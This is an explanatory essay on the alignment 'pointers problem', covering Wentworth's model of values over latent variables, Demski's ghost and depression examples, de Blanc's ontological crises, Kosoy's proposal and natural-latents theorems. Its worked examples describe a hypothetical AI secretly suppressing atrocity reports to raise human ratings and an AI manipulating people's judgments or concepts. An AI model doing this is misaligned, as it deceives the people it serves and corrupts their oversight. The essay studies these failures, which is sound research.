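# The pointers problem: human values as functions of latent variables

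## The argument and its opening example, a hidden atrocity

The pointers problem arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to build artificial intelligence that does what people want. People never directly observe much of what they want, such as a friend's happiness. They infer it using their own model of the world, and an AI's model may be quite different. The problem is to identify what in the AI's model, or in the world itself, corresponds to the things people want, and then to make that the AI's aim. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described the problem this way in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work in the field. He considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. He exempted only AI that purely imitates humans, which he thought would have other problems.

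The opening example is an AI that is trying to find out what a person values. It shows the person snapshots of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. Nobody can inspect a whole world, so the person relies on some pictures, video and descriptions. One of these worlds has an ongoing genocide in a country that gets little attention. The AI does not yet know that the genocide matters, so it does not point it out, and the person ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. A few other worlds come with pictures of mass graves, mostly taken from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those low. The AI could conclude from these rankings that the person dislikes worlds in which mass graves appear on the news, and if it acted on that conclusion, it would keep atrocities out of the news.

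The person objects to the killing, not to the coverage of it. That difference is hard to state in terms an AI could use, and Wentworth builds a small formal model to show why.

### The set-up

A world-model is an agent's internal, probabilistic picture of what exists and how things affect each other. Some of its variables are observables, whose values the agent receives directly, such as the light reaching its eyes or the reading on an instrument. The rest are latent variables, which the agent can only infer from observables. Another person's happiness is latent, and so are rocks and cars, which people perceive only through patterns of light and sound. Atoms are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

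Wentworth's stand-in for a human being is an idealised agent with such a model. It is Bayesian, meaning that it holds probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Its model is a causal graph over variables X, with arrows running from causes to effects and no loops. It also has a utility function u(X), which scores states of those variables by how much the agent values them. Since the agent rarely knows the state of X, it works with estimated utility, E[u(X)], the average of u over the possible states weighted by their probabilities. It picks the action that maximises

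E[u(X) | do(action)].

The notation do(action) distinguishes making something happen from learning that it happened. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. An agent choosing an action needs the probabilities that hold when it sets a variable itself.

This agent has no biases and no weakness of will. Wentworth also places it outside the world it reasons about, which avoids the puzzles of an agent that is part of its own environment. These simplifications strengthen his case, because human irrationality cannot be the cause of any problem that arises here.

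One objection comes up at once. People seem to care about billions of strangers, and nobody's head has room for billions of variables. Wentworth borrows an answer from programming, lazy evaluation: a program stores a rule for producing data and computes only the entries that some query needs, so that even an infinite list fits in a small memory. Values can work in the same way. Suppose utility is a sum with one term per person,

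u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ),

and a decision affects only X₃. Every other term is the same whichever option the agent picks, so it cancels out of the comparison. The agent has to estimate f(X₃) under each option and can ignore the rest. In Wentworth's illustration a stranger in Mumbai has a term in the sum, and he never needs to think about that stranger, because nothing he does changes the stranger's life in a way he could predict. He can value the happiness of people he does not know exist. For an AI trying to learn values this has an awkward consequence. The person's head contains no finished total to read off, only a way of comparing options that differ in a few respects.

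### From latent variables to a dilemma

The argument starts from the claim that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. People care about other people, forests and houses, and hardly at all about photon counts. Few critics dispute this claim.

Wentworth adds that people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may hope that an acquaintance who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. In a later comment on the essay, he imagined customers paying to have names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that leaves the solar system. If a technician took the plaque off before launch, they would never know, but they would still have grounds to complain. An AI that only convinces people that all is well has therefore not given them what they wanted.

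The inputs to people's values are high-level things in their models of the world, not the world's complete physical state. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they do not care about molecules as such. A person's world-model defines what counts as "a person" or "happy", and where one such thing stops and another starts. Outside that model, the variable may have no definition. Wentworth even calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of data.

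The two convictions are in tension because people want their values satisfied in reality, not just in their heads, yet the things they value are defined in their heads. An AI that tries to help needs a model of the world, and both obvious choices are bad. If it uses the human's model, it inherits the human's mistakes and predicts badly. A better model has a different ontology (the set of things and properties that a model treats as existing), which may lack the variables that the human's utility function needs.

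Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had earlier warned that "the human's values" is itself a latent variable in the AI's model, so errors in that model could distort it badly. Wentworth thinks there is a deeper problem, because the inputs to those values are in the human's model, which AI designers do not get to choose. Perfecting the AI's model would not solve that problem.

He therefore defines the pointers problem with two questions. Given the latent variables in one agent's world-model, which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to them, if any do? And what does "correspond" mean, precisely enough to turn it into an objective for an AI? He argues that without answers, it is unclear what *learning* someone's values would even mean. He compares this situation to a program that is supposed to learn to imitate grep, a standard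 text-search tool, but has no access to text and no way to take it in.

### The atrocity in numbers

A small version of the opening example lets us calculate the gap between utility and estimated utility. Let G be the event that an atrocity takes place, with probability 0.1. If G occurs, the press reports it with probability 0.5, and it never reports an atrocity that did not happen. Utility is −100 if G occurs and 0 otherwise. The person sees only whether there is a report.

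If G is reported, the person is certain it happened and estimates the utility at −100. The probability that G happens and goes unreported is 0.05, and the total probability of silence is 0.95, so the chance of G given silence is 0.05/0.95, about 5.3%, and the estimate is about −5.3. The average rating over both cases is 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × (−5.3), or −10. This equals the expected utility of the world itself, 0.1 × (−100), because the estimates of a Bayesian whose model is correct always average out to the true expected value.

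Suppose an AI that aims for high ratings secretly suppresses all reports. The person never sees a report, so they rate every world at −5.3. The average rating rises by 4.7, but the world is no better because atrocities happen as often as before.

The gain comes entirely from the difference between observing silence and causing it. Silence from a free press is evidence that nothing happened, but imposed silence is not evidence either way, so the probability of G stays at 0.1. A person who knew of the suppression would answer −10 every time, and the AI would gain nothing. Imitating the person's judgment more faithfully would not help, because a perfect copy of this person, looking at the same silence, would also say −5.3. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the general point in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021),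 a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, that options that look good to a perfectly modelled human can still differ from options that are good.

### Ranking actions instead of pictures

This resembles wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of the signal meant to measure its performance. Wentworth therefore tries a typical remedy for wireheading. Instead of showing pictures, the AI tells the person what actions it could take and asks the person to rank them. The objective becomes maximising E[u(X) | do(the AI's action)], computed in the person's own model, the only place where u is defined.

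In the small example the remedy works.

| What the AI does | Average rating, person sees only the news | Rating, person ranks the action itself | Expected utility in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Secretly suppresses reports | −5.3 | −10 | −10 |
| Secretly prevents the atrocity | −5.3 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges AIs by the news rates one that hides atrocities the same as one that prevents them, even though judging their actions would immediately show the difference.

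Outside the small example, Wentworth lists three things the remedy needs. First, the person must have enough processing power to trace all the effects of an action, and a real plan from a capable AI might have thousands of steps. Second, the person's model must predict those effects correctly. If the AI proposes a trade agreement that would raise the probability of G from 0.1 to 0.3 through an arms supplier the person has never heard of, the person sees no connection and rates the agreement at −10, when its expected utility is −30. Third, the action must fit into the person's model. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering proposed to a thinker from before modern science, whose picture of the world may contain nothing for the proposal to act on.

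He regards the requirement of accuracy as the murkiest of these. People normally check a model against what they observe, but here the model must be accurate about latent variables, and observations may not settle whether it is. Suppose instead that atrocities have probability 0.2 and the press reports only a quarter of them. Reports still turn up 5% of the time, so no one could tell the two models apart by reading more newspapers. Yet someone who holds the new model rates silence at about −15.8 and the world as a whole at −20, twice as bad as before. Both models fit the observations perfectly, so preferring one means making a claim about G itself. If G had no counterpart in reality, it is hard to see what "the more accurate model" could mean.

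### What behaviour cannot reveal

Perhaps the AI could do without ratings, watch how people act and work backwards to what they value. Wentworth shows that this fails even for his ideal agent, and the proof takes a few lines. Write o for everything the person will ever observe and a for everything the person does. Define a new utility function that averages the latent variables away:

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(a)].

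The expected utility of any course of action is then

E[u(X) | do(a)] = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · u′(o, a).

The left side is the score that an agent with utility u gives the action, and the right side is the score an agent with utility u′ gives it. The two scores are equal for every action, so both agents always make the same choices, even though u depends on the atrocity itself and u′ depends only on reports and the person's own conduct.

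u′ is −100 when there is a report and −5.3 when there is none. It is −10 if the person has personally silenced the press, and 0 if they have personally prevented the killing. An agent with these odd preferences gains nothing from censorship and would give up as much as 10 units of utility to prevent an atrocity. The same is true of someone who cares about the victims, and no experiment on the two agents' choices can tell them apart.

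The difference between u and u′ matters a lot for an AI that wants to help. The AI's secret actions are not among the person's observations or actions. If it concludes that the person's utility is u′, it gets −5.3 whether it hides atrocities or prevents them, and will presumably do whichever is easier. If it concludes that the utility is u, only prevention helps.

Decision theory has well-known theorems that recover a unique utility function from an agent's choices. Demski explains that they help little here because they require the agent to choose among far more options than anyone could offer. Leonard Savage's version requires a preference between all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world, and many of those assignments are nonsense. Choices about a prize that depended on G, whether or not anyone ever learned of G, would distinguish u from u′, but nobody could award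 that prize without learning of G. Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result that a preference for simple explanations does not identify the right values from behaviour, and can easily favour the right values with the sign flipped. Armstrong's result concerns people who may be irrational in unknown ways, whereas Wentworth's problem remains even when the agent is perfectly rational.

The difficulty is greater with strangers. A person's choices carry no information about how much they care about the happiness of prisoners in North Korea if nothing they do affects it. One reader proposed measuring concern by comparing what people do for distant others with the most they could have done. Wentworth replied that choices contain too little information for this. When someone gives a dollar to one person out of many, an observer learns whom the giver put first, but not how the others compare.

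Another reader doubted that people care about the truth at all, beyond their own estimates of it. On this view, a man wants his friend to be really happy, and not just to seem so, because he expects a pretence to break down eventually and cares how things will look to him in the end. That is very nearly the hypothesis that his utility is u′. The plaque on the spacecraft counts against it, since the customers there never find out. But that example relies on what people say they would mind, and by Wentworth's own proof no record of choices could settle the question. If anything can, it will be what goes on inside the person's head. An AI that could look there would still need to work out what the variables it found refer to.

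### The name, and where the claim stands

Wentworth took the name from Demski, who wrote "Stable Pointers to Value" (2017, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency*). In a sequel, "Stable Pointers to Value II" (2018), Demski asked how an AI that learns a goal from human labels could aim at the thing people were labelling rather than at the labels. Wentworth was fairly sure that they had the same problem in mind, and Demski agreed. The word "pointers" fits because latent variables feel, to the person who has them, like pointers to real things rather than parts of a model. The problem is to find out what, if anything, they point to.

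Wentworth still held this view in January 2025. In an essay on what the phrase "the alignment problem" refers to, he again described an agent's goals as ranging over latent variables rather than observables or low-level physical states. He also listed what kind of inputs a goal takes as one of the central open questions.

The hidden atrocity illustrates only part of what Wentworth had in mind. Demski distinguishes the difficulty people have in evaluating what they care about, because a world is too big to look at, from the problem of an AI whose ontology lacks those things. He reads Wentworth's essay as mainly about the second problem, while the atrocity mostly illustrates the first. The AI in the example can represent a mass killing as well as the person can, and the two would agree on what it means for one to have happened. Wentworth concedes this, noting that saying an estimate has drifted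 from real utility assumes that a real utility exists. That assumption is safe for G but not for the happiness of ghosts, which he also mentions.

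## Ghosts and depression: valued things an AI's model may lack

Some people want ghosts to be happy. They want this to be true, and not just to believe it. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what an AI should do for such a person if there are no ghosts.

The natural answer is that the AI should do nothing, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. One reader of the essay pointed out that even a disbeliever can hold the preference "if ghosts exist, I want them to be happy", so learning that there are none doesn't change it. Another thought the AI could do whatever would please ghosts if they were real, based on the person's beliefs about what ghosts like. Demski replied that this suits only someone who would keep believing in ghosts despite all evidence.

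In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski agrees that the example is too easy and revises it. Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. You cite the ancestors' wishes to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, but then you learn that there are no ghosts.

Even this need not be a problem for an AI that can predict how you would adjust, so Demski adds that you do not trust your own adjustment. You might drop the explanations and keep the values, so that lying is still wrong. You might drop every value you had explained by ghosts, leaving physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have held anyway and which the ghost ideology had warped. An AI could perhaps predict which you would do, but you would not accept the prediction as an answer to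 what you should now value. Demski says you would need philosophical help, and he considers this the essence of the problem.

One commenter doubted that real minds are so fragile. On this view, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, and only a few of them depend on ghosts. The rest, such as the urge to protect one's family, would not change. One can invent a mind whose values all depend on a single variable, but there is little reason to expect such a mind to exist.

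That seems a good reply about ghosts, but Demski has the wider worry that hardly anything people value is "real" in the sense of appearing in a fundamental description of the world, and that an AI might predict accurately without concepts such as tables or happiness. One reader mentioned the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that conscious experience itself may exist in people's models but not in the world, which would be a problem for most of ethics.

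### One agent that changes its mind

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's values refer to things that its new model of the world does not contain. *Ontological crisis*, an entry in LessWrong's community encyclopedia, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the human example. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies the machine version. It describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, so its goal no longer has any inputs.

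An agent that cared only about its own sensor readings would never face such a crisis, because the readings stay the same whichever model explains them. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent's builders want changes in the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. The AI that suppresses news of atrocities is an example of such manipulation.

De Blanc's own method starts with an old model O₀, on whose states the utility function U is defined, and a new model O₁ that the agent now finds more accurate. Each model has finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then scores a new state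 by averaging U over that distribution.

A good φ makes the two models nearly interchangeable. De Blanc therefore also looks for a mapping ψ in the opposite direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it may not be a true inverse.) Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and translated states should predict the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when the approximation Q equals P and grows as Q gets worse. He then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

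Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra mapping in each of the two sensor terms, which would give tables of the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, the second place to the second and the fourth to the third. The middle place splits about evenly between the old second and third places. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would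 expect.

The goal in this example is easy because the sensors pick out the right end in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same φ would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five places and about 0.5 to the middle one. That may be a sensible compromise, but a close match between the models' predictions is not evidence that the agent should want it.

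De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It also cannot leave a new state untranslated, because φ must turn each one into some mixture of old states. If every state of the old model contains either happy ghosts or unhappy ghosts, φ will turn every state of a world without ghosts into some mixture of those states.

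The pointers problem is harder than de Blanc's because it involves two agents. De Blanc's agent has both of its models written out in the same format. An AI trying to help a person has only its own model and must infer the person's from outside. Its sensors and possible actions also differ from the person's. The person may never adopt the AI's model, so they may never look back and approve of the translation.

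### Depression as a hidden cause and as a web

Demski's main example of the two-agent problem is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that produces poor sleep, low mood, fatigue and other symptoms. He notes that many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. For five symptoms, a model with a hidden cause needs five links, one to each symptom, while a model without a hidden cause may need ten, one for every pair.

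The hidden cause is therefore convenient to believe in. Demski says a latent variable is worth using when it fits the data at least as well, makes the model shorter and does not take too long to compute, and he suspects that evolution shaped the brain by similar criteria. But using the variable also commits a person to a fact about the world beyond the symptoms. People may invent the variable because it helps them predict, then come to care about it for its own sake.

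A model can fit the data well even if the hidden cause it assumes does not exist. Imai's slides *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2021), which discuss work by the statisticians VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, list depression as a typical latent variable. The standard model treats each measured symptom as a multiple of one hidden factor plus noise, Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ. Many researchers estimate η and then interpret its relation to other outcomes as causal. Imai objects that the model cannot distinguish a factor that is a real cause from one that only summarises the measurements. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt derived a statistical test of the causal interpretation.

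The right treatment can depend on which picture is correct. If a hidden cause produces the symptoms, curing the insomnia alone leaves the depression unchanged, but if the symptoms cause one another, better sleep may relieve all of them.

Demski imagines people who want to eliminate depression but cannot keep track of its web of symptoms. An AI understands that web in detail but has no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is cured, though that is a tempting way to influence a variable it does not believe in. It also should not adopt their cruder model, because it would lose the knowledge that made it useful.

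Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and finding the most faithful translation. "Depression" has no obvious translation into the web. It could become the number of symptoms present or the strength of the links between them. Someone whose symptoms have lifted while the links remain strong would count as well under the first translation but still ill under the second. Demski thinks translation is close to the right idea but has two objections. There may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. He also sees no strong reason why the people being helped should want a translation.

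### Tracking the truth by the person's own standards

Those people can watch the AI, look at its design and form beliefs about whether it is getting rid of depression. Demski bases his criterion on this. In the person's own model, the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is should correlate robustly with how depressed they really are. A correlation with the *person's* estimate would be the wrong target, because the AI could achieve it by fooling the person.

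By this standard, people can trust the AI's judgment more than their own. Demski gives the example of a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology, and who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might well trust that psychiatrist over yourself to say how depressed someone is, even if you could not follow the theory. You can have a concept without thinking you are the best judge of where it applies. But since the variable may not exist objectively, Demski leaves it to people to decide what counts as judging it more accurately. He proposes that an AI should maximise people's values using models that those people think track what they care about well.

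He counts this as progress on two of the five problems he groups under the name "pointers". One is the mismatch of ontologies. The other is that people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, which requires a definition of what evaluating them *better* would mean. The remaining three are how a small amount of information could direct an AI towards values that nobody can write out in full, how to identify values when behaviour doesn't determine them, and how to stop the AI from manipulating its own feedback or the people it serves. Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate target to go wrong once someone optimises it hard, underlies all of these problems.

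Manipulation particularly threatens a criterion that relies on people's judgment. An AI that serves people's concept of depression might find it easier to change the concept than to help the patients. Demski discusses a proposal, which he thinks came from Stuart Armstrong, to delete the manipulative causal paths from the AI's model before it makes a decision. He is not sure how anyone would identify those paths, and deleting them could make the AI's predictions absurd. Suppose the AI must not manipulate its creator, Sally, who is in a room with Ben, and the two are equally suggestible. The AI would plan as if the same words would sway Ben but not Sally, so its plans might make no sense in the real world.

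### Whose beliefs the AI should start from

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski went further and questioned whether anyone should impose a method of translation from outside. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and a person does not trust that belief, the AI may make plans that the person has good reason to reject, even if it has their utility function exactly right. So Demski wants the AI to start from the person's prior, meaning their beliefs before seeing the evidence. He argues that this need not lose anything, because if the person would trust the AI's more sophisticated model, an AI reasoning from their prior would trust it too.

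An earlier post by Demski along these lines met a lot of resistance, since real human beliefs are full of errors. He answers that the AI should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not one extracted from their brains or behaviour. People have often found that something they valued was not part of the real world, and the AI should learn their views about better and worse ways to cope with that.

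Wentworth disagrees on one point. He thinks a general method for finding correspondences between models is probably possible, as long as it can return an error. For ghosts, it would report no match, which is better than returning a wrong one. He expects such errors to be fairly rare in practice if, as he believes, different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, and that an ideal solution would still need the philosophical work Demski has in mind.

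So the two agree about ghosts, which no method can translate. Depression is harder for Wentworth's method. The network of symptoms is real and something in it surely corresponds to the word, but the method would have to choose between several candidates or detect that it can't.

### A model in which the crisis cannot arise

In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the question important but not especially new, since Wentworth cites Demski's earlier work. She also thought it very similar to the ontological crisis that de Blanc describes. She thought the paper lacked an account of the person as someone who learns. People have a prior over many possible world-models rather than one fixed model, and a learner's utility function has to make sense in all of them.

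Her proposal begins with a coarse "ontological model" that never changes. It has a set of states S_ont and a reward r(s) for each of them, and it says only loosely what follows from each action. Instead of a single probability distribution over the next state and observation, it gives a whole set of permitted distributions. Every hypothesis in the agent's prior is a more detailed model with its own states S and an interpretation map

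ι: S → S_ont,

which assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. The detailed predictions, once mapped back, must agree with what the coarse model permits. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(ι(s)).

Kosoy gives no example, but depression can serve as one. The coarse states could be "well" and "depressed", with a coarse model that specifies only that the monthly chance of recovery is between 5% and 50%. Under one hypothesis, depression has a single hidden cause. Under another, it is a web of five symptoms, each present or absent, which makes 32 detailed states. The web hypothesis includes a map from these detailed states to the coarse ones, and a person counts as depressed if at least three symptoms are present. The agent can become convinced of the web hypothesis and still know what it wants, because the hypothesis included this map from the start.

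The sets of distributions come from infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for learners in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly, which Kosoy described in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Averaging each set into a single distribution would defeat the purpose, she explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), because an ordinary Bayesian learner has guarantees only in environments that match something in its prior. In the coarse model, the looseness also allows for many different worlds, so the agent still has something to learn.

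The composition r(ι(s)) has the same form as de Blanc's. De Blanc searches for a mapping after the crisis has begun, whereas Kosoy admits only hypotheses that already have one. As a result, the agent can never believe a hypothesis that does not fit its coarse model. An ancestor-worshipper whose coarse states all include ghosts would have to find ghosts in every possible world. How restrictive this is depends on how much freedom the coarse model allows, and Kosoy does not say how to find a person's coarse model.

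To transfer the user's values to an AI, Kosoy follows Demski and gives the AI both the user's prior and utility function, so that running it is rational from the user's point of view. But inferring a person's prior and utility function from their behavior requires assuming that they already act almost optimally, given their own beliefs and goals. This raises the question of how an AI with the same beliefs and goals could do any better.

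She answers that the AI has different ways of observing and acting. These can include the greater intelligence people expect of an AI, because she treats a programmable computer as one more piece of equipment an agent can use. An AI with access to one can consider a richer range of hypotheses than the user can.

Kosoy leaves open what the agent is guaranteed to learn when several hypotheses predict the same observations. In the depression example, two hypotheses could describe the same web and differ only in whether three symptoms or four count as depression. Studies of patients might never distinguish the two hypotheses, even though they reward different outcomes.

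### Whether there are unique values to point to

All these proposals assume that a person has definite values. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that people have no unique set of true values, because a human can be modelled in many ways that each yield somewhat different values. He compared this to approximating π by a fraction. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer and 355/113 is closer still. The best choice depends on what you need it for, and none of them is the true fraction for π. Modelling a person involves a vast number of such trade-offs.

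Steiner concluded that the most people can ask of an AI is to model them well and satisfy the values in that model. They cannot require it to maximise their true values. He found this partly reassuring, because the requirements for a good model can include people's own opinions about which of their habits are biases. In a later comment he applied the idea to ghosts. Someone who lights incense for ghosts may do it for the ghosts' sake, to fit in, or because they like incense. If there are no ghosts, an AI that considers only the first motive has no reason to keep the custom going, even though the person may still value fitting in or the incense itself.

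Wentworth replied that a person's values may well leave some options unranked, but that this does not remove the problem. One can represent such a person as a committee of agents, each with a complete ranking, and every member still cares about latent variables.

Wentworth also denied that having many possible descriptions rules out a single right answer. If he builds a robot and writes a utility function into its code, an observer could describe the robot as an electronic circuit or as a program, and might attribute different goals to it in each case. Some of its parts may have small control loops with goals of their own. Yet when Wentworth talks about "the utility function I hard-coded", it is clear which one he means. His own model of the world determines the level of description, although specifying exactly which physical thing the phrase refers to is another case of the pointers problem.

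The analogy shows that a phrase can refer to one particular thing in a system even when the system has many valid descriptions. But the robot's builder wrote its utility function and can say which one it was. Nobody wrote a utility function into human beings, so if "human values" has a single referent, something else has to determine it.

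## Trees and temperature: concepts that different minds can share

An accurate model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to ghosts, and it may contain several things that correspond to depression. Trees seem easier to match, because a person and an AI would probably both treat a tree as an object distinct from the soil and air around it, even if they represent it in very different ways. Wentworth suspects that most of what people care about resembles trees in this respect. If so, the world itself does much to determine what human concepts refer to.

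Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The second is that these small summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same concepts. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third.

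He believes the first claim mainly because of chaos. When balls bounce around in a box, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their positions and speeds. Before long, an observer can predict nothing beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had pursued a similar idea, points out that this holds for a superintelligence too. Unless it knows the starting conditions perfectly and simulates every particle, it can't improve on the prediction that uses the energy.

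If the hypothesis is true, the things that human values refer to will generally also appear in an AI's model. People could also specify those things by studying the world, without first decoding a human brain. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take in any environment and list its natural concepts. Such a tool would answer much of the first question in the pointers problem, namely what in another model corresponds to a person's latent variables.

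### Temperature in two models

The third claim needs a definition of "the same concept" that applies to minds with different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) supply one in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but whose latent variables may have nothing obvious in common. In an example from Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice thinks a list of numbers came from rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. Alice wants to know when she can be sure her latent variable is also present in Bob's model, whatever that model looks like.

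The answer uses two conditions. A latent M *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once M is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) · P(x₂ | m).

A latent R is *redundant* if each observable alone is enough to work it out:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, and the standard example is the temperature of a gas. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by examining the molecules in the other, so the temperature mediates between them. Anyone can also measure the temperature from either region alone, so the temperature is redundant.

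Other variables meet only one condition. The complete state of the first region trivially mediates, but nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is hotter than 20°C is redundant but does not mediate, because two regions of a gas known to be above 20°C still carry information about each other's exact temperature.

### Why only natural latents are sure to translate

The first theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose M mediates, R is redundant, and some value m of M leaves two values of R possible, r and r′. Then, given m, X₁ might indicate r, and X₂ might indicate r′. Since the two observables are independent given m, both could happen at once. But X₁ and X₂ can never indicate different values of R, because each determines R. So m must leave only one value of R possible.

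Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates between the same observables, Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

The second theorem is that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, but they place no other restriction on Bob's. Bob can therefore use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. For Alice's latent to be a function of his, she must be able to compute it from X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so she must also be able to compute it from X₂, which means her latent satisfies the redundancy condition.

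Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorems allow for error. The error is measured using entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. If mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, then M leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. She starts out considering every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. R is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and on average it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair. The theorem then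 guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

### How the world divides into observables

An illness shows how much depends on the choice of observables. Suppose half of all patients have it, and that a symptom appears on any given day with probability 0.8 in someone who is ill and 0.2 in someone who is not. Given the patient's condition, different days are independent, so the illness mediates between them. Before any reading there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the patient is ill. A single reading makes the better guess 80% likely and leaves

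−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Redundancy fails badly here. If Bob's latent is just the first day's reading, he can infer little from it about the variable Alice calls "illness", even though he and Alice make identical predictions about the two days.

If each observable is instead a batch of readings, about 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain with five readings per batch, and about 0.002 bits with 25. With 25 readings, the same illness is an almost perfect natural latent. Two agents are guaranteed to share the concept if they compare whole case histories, but not if they compare single readings. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they get much better error bounds by treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

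More readings can fix the illness example, but other choices, such as which variables to use, are harder to settle. In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's programme that included an example with two particles. Suppose both particles are always on the same side of a central point. Which side they are on is then redundant information, because it can be worked out from the position of either particle. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the information may no longer be redundant.

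Wentworth replied that space and causation strongly favour some divisions over others. He argued that nothing that evolves in the physical world senses a mixture of five distant places at once, and that the theorems hold however a mind describes each separate place. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass is a reasonable thing to track. Another critic extends the doubt to temperature, because deriving it from the motion of molecules already requires choosing which details to ignore.

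Wentworth's reply seems right for many everyday objects, which people and machines both encounter as things with a location. It is less clear what would correspond to location for a concept such as fairness.

### What a guarantee of translation leaves out

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable and the two observables are independent given its value. Many pairs of variables share information without meeting these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, but offer no general test for when a good approximation exists.

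The theorems allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they also assume that the agents agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. This may be hard to satisfy with a superintelligence, which would presumably predict many things better than people do. The assumption is milder than it sounds, because the agents only need to find some part of the world on which their predictions match. They may disagree about everything else and may have learned from different data.

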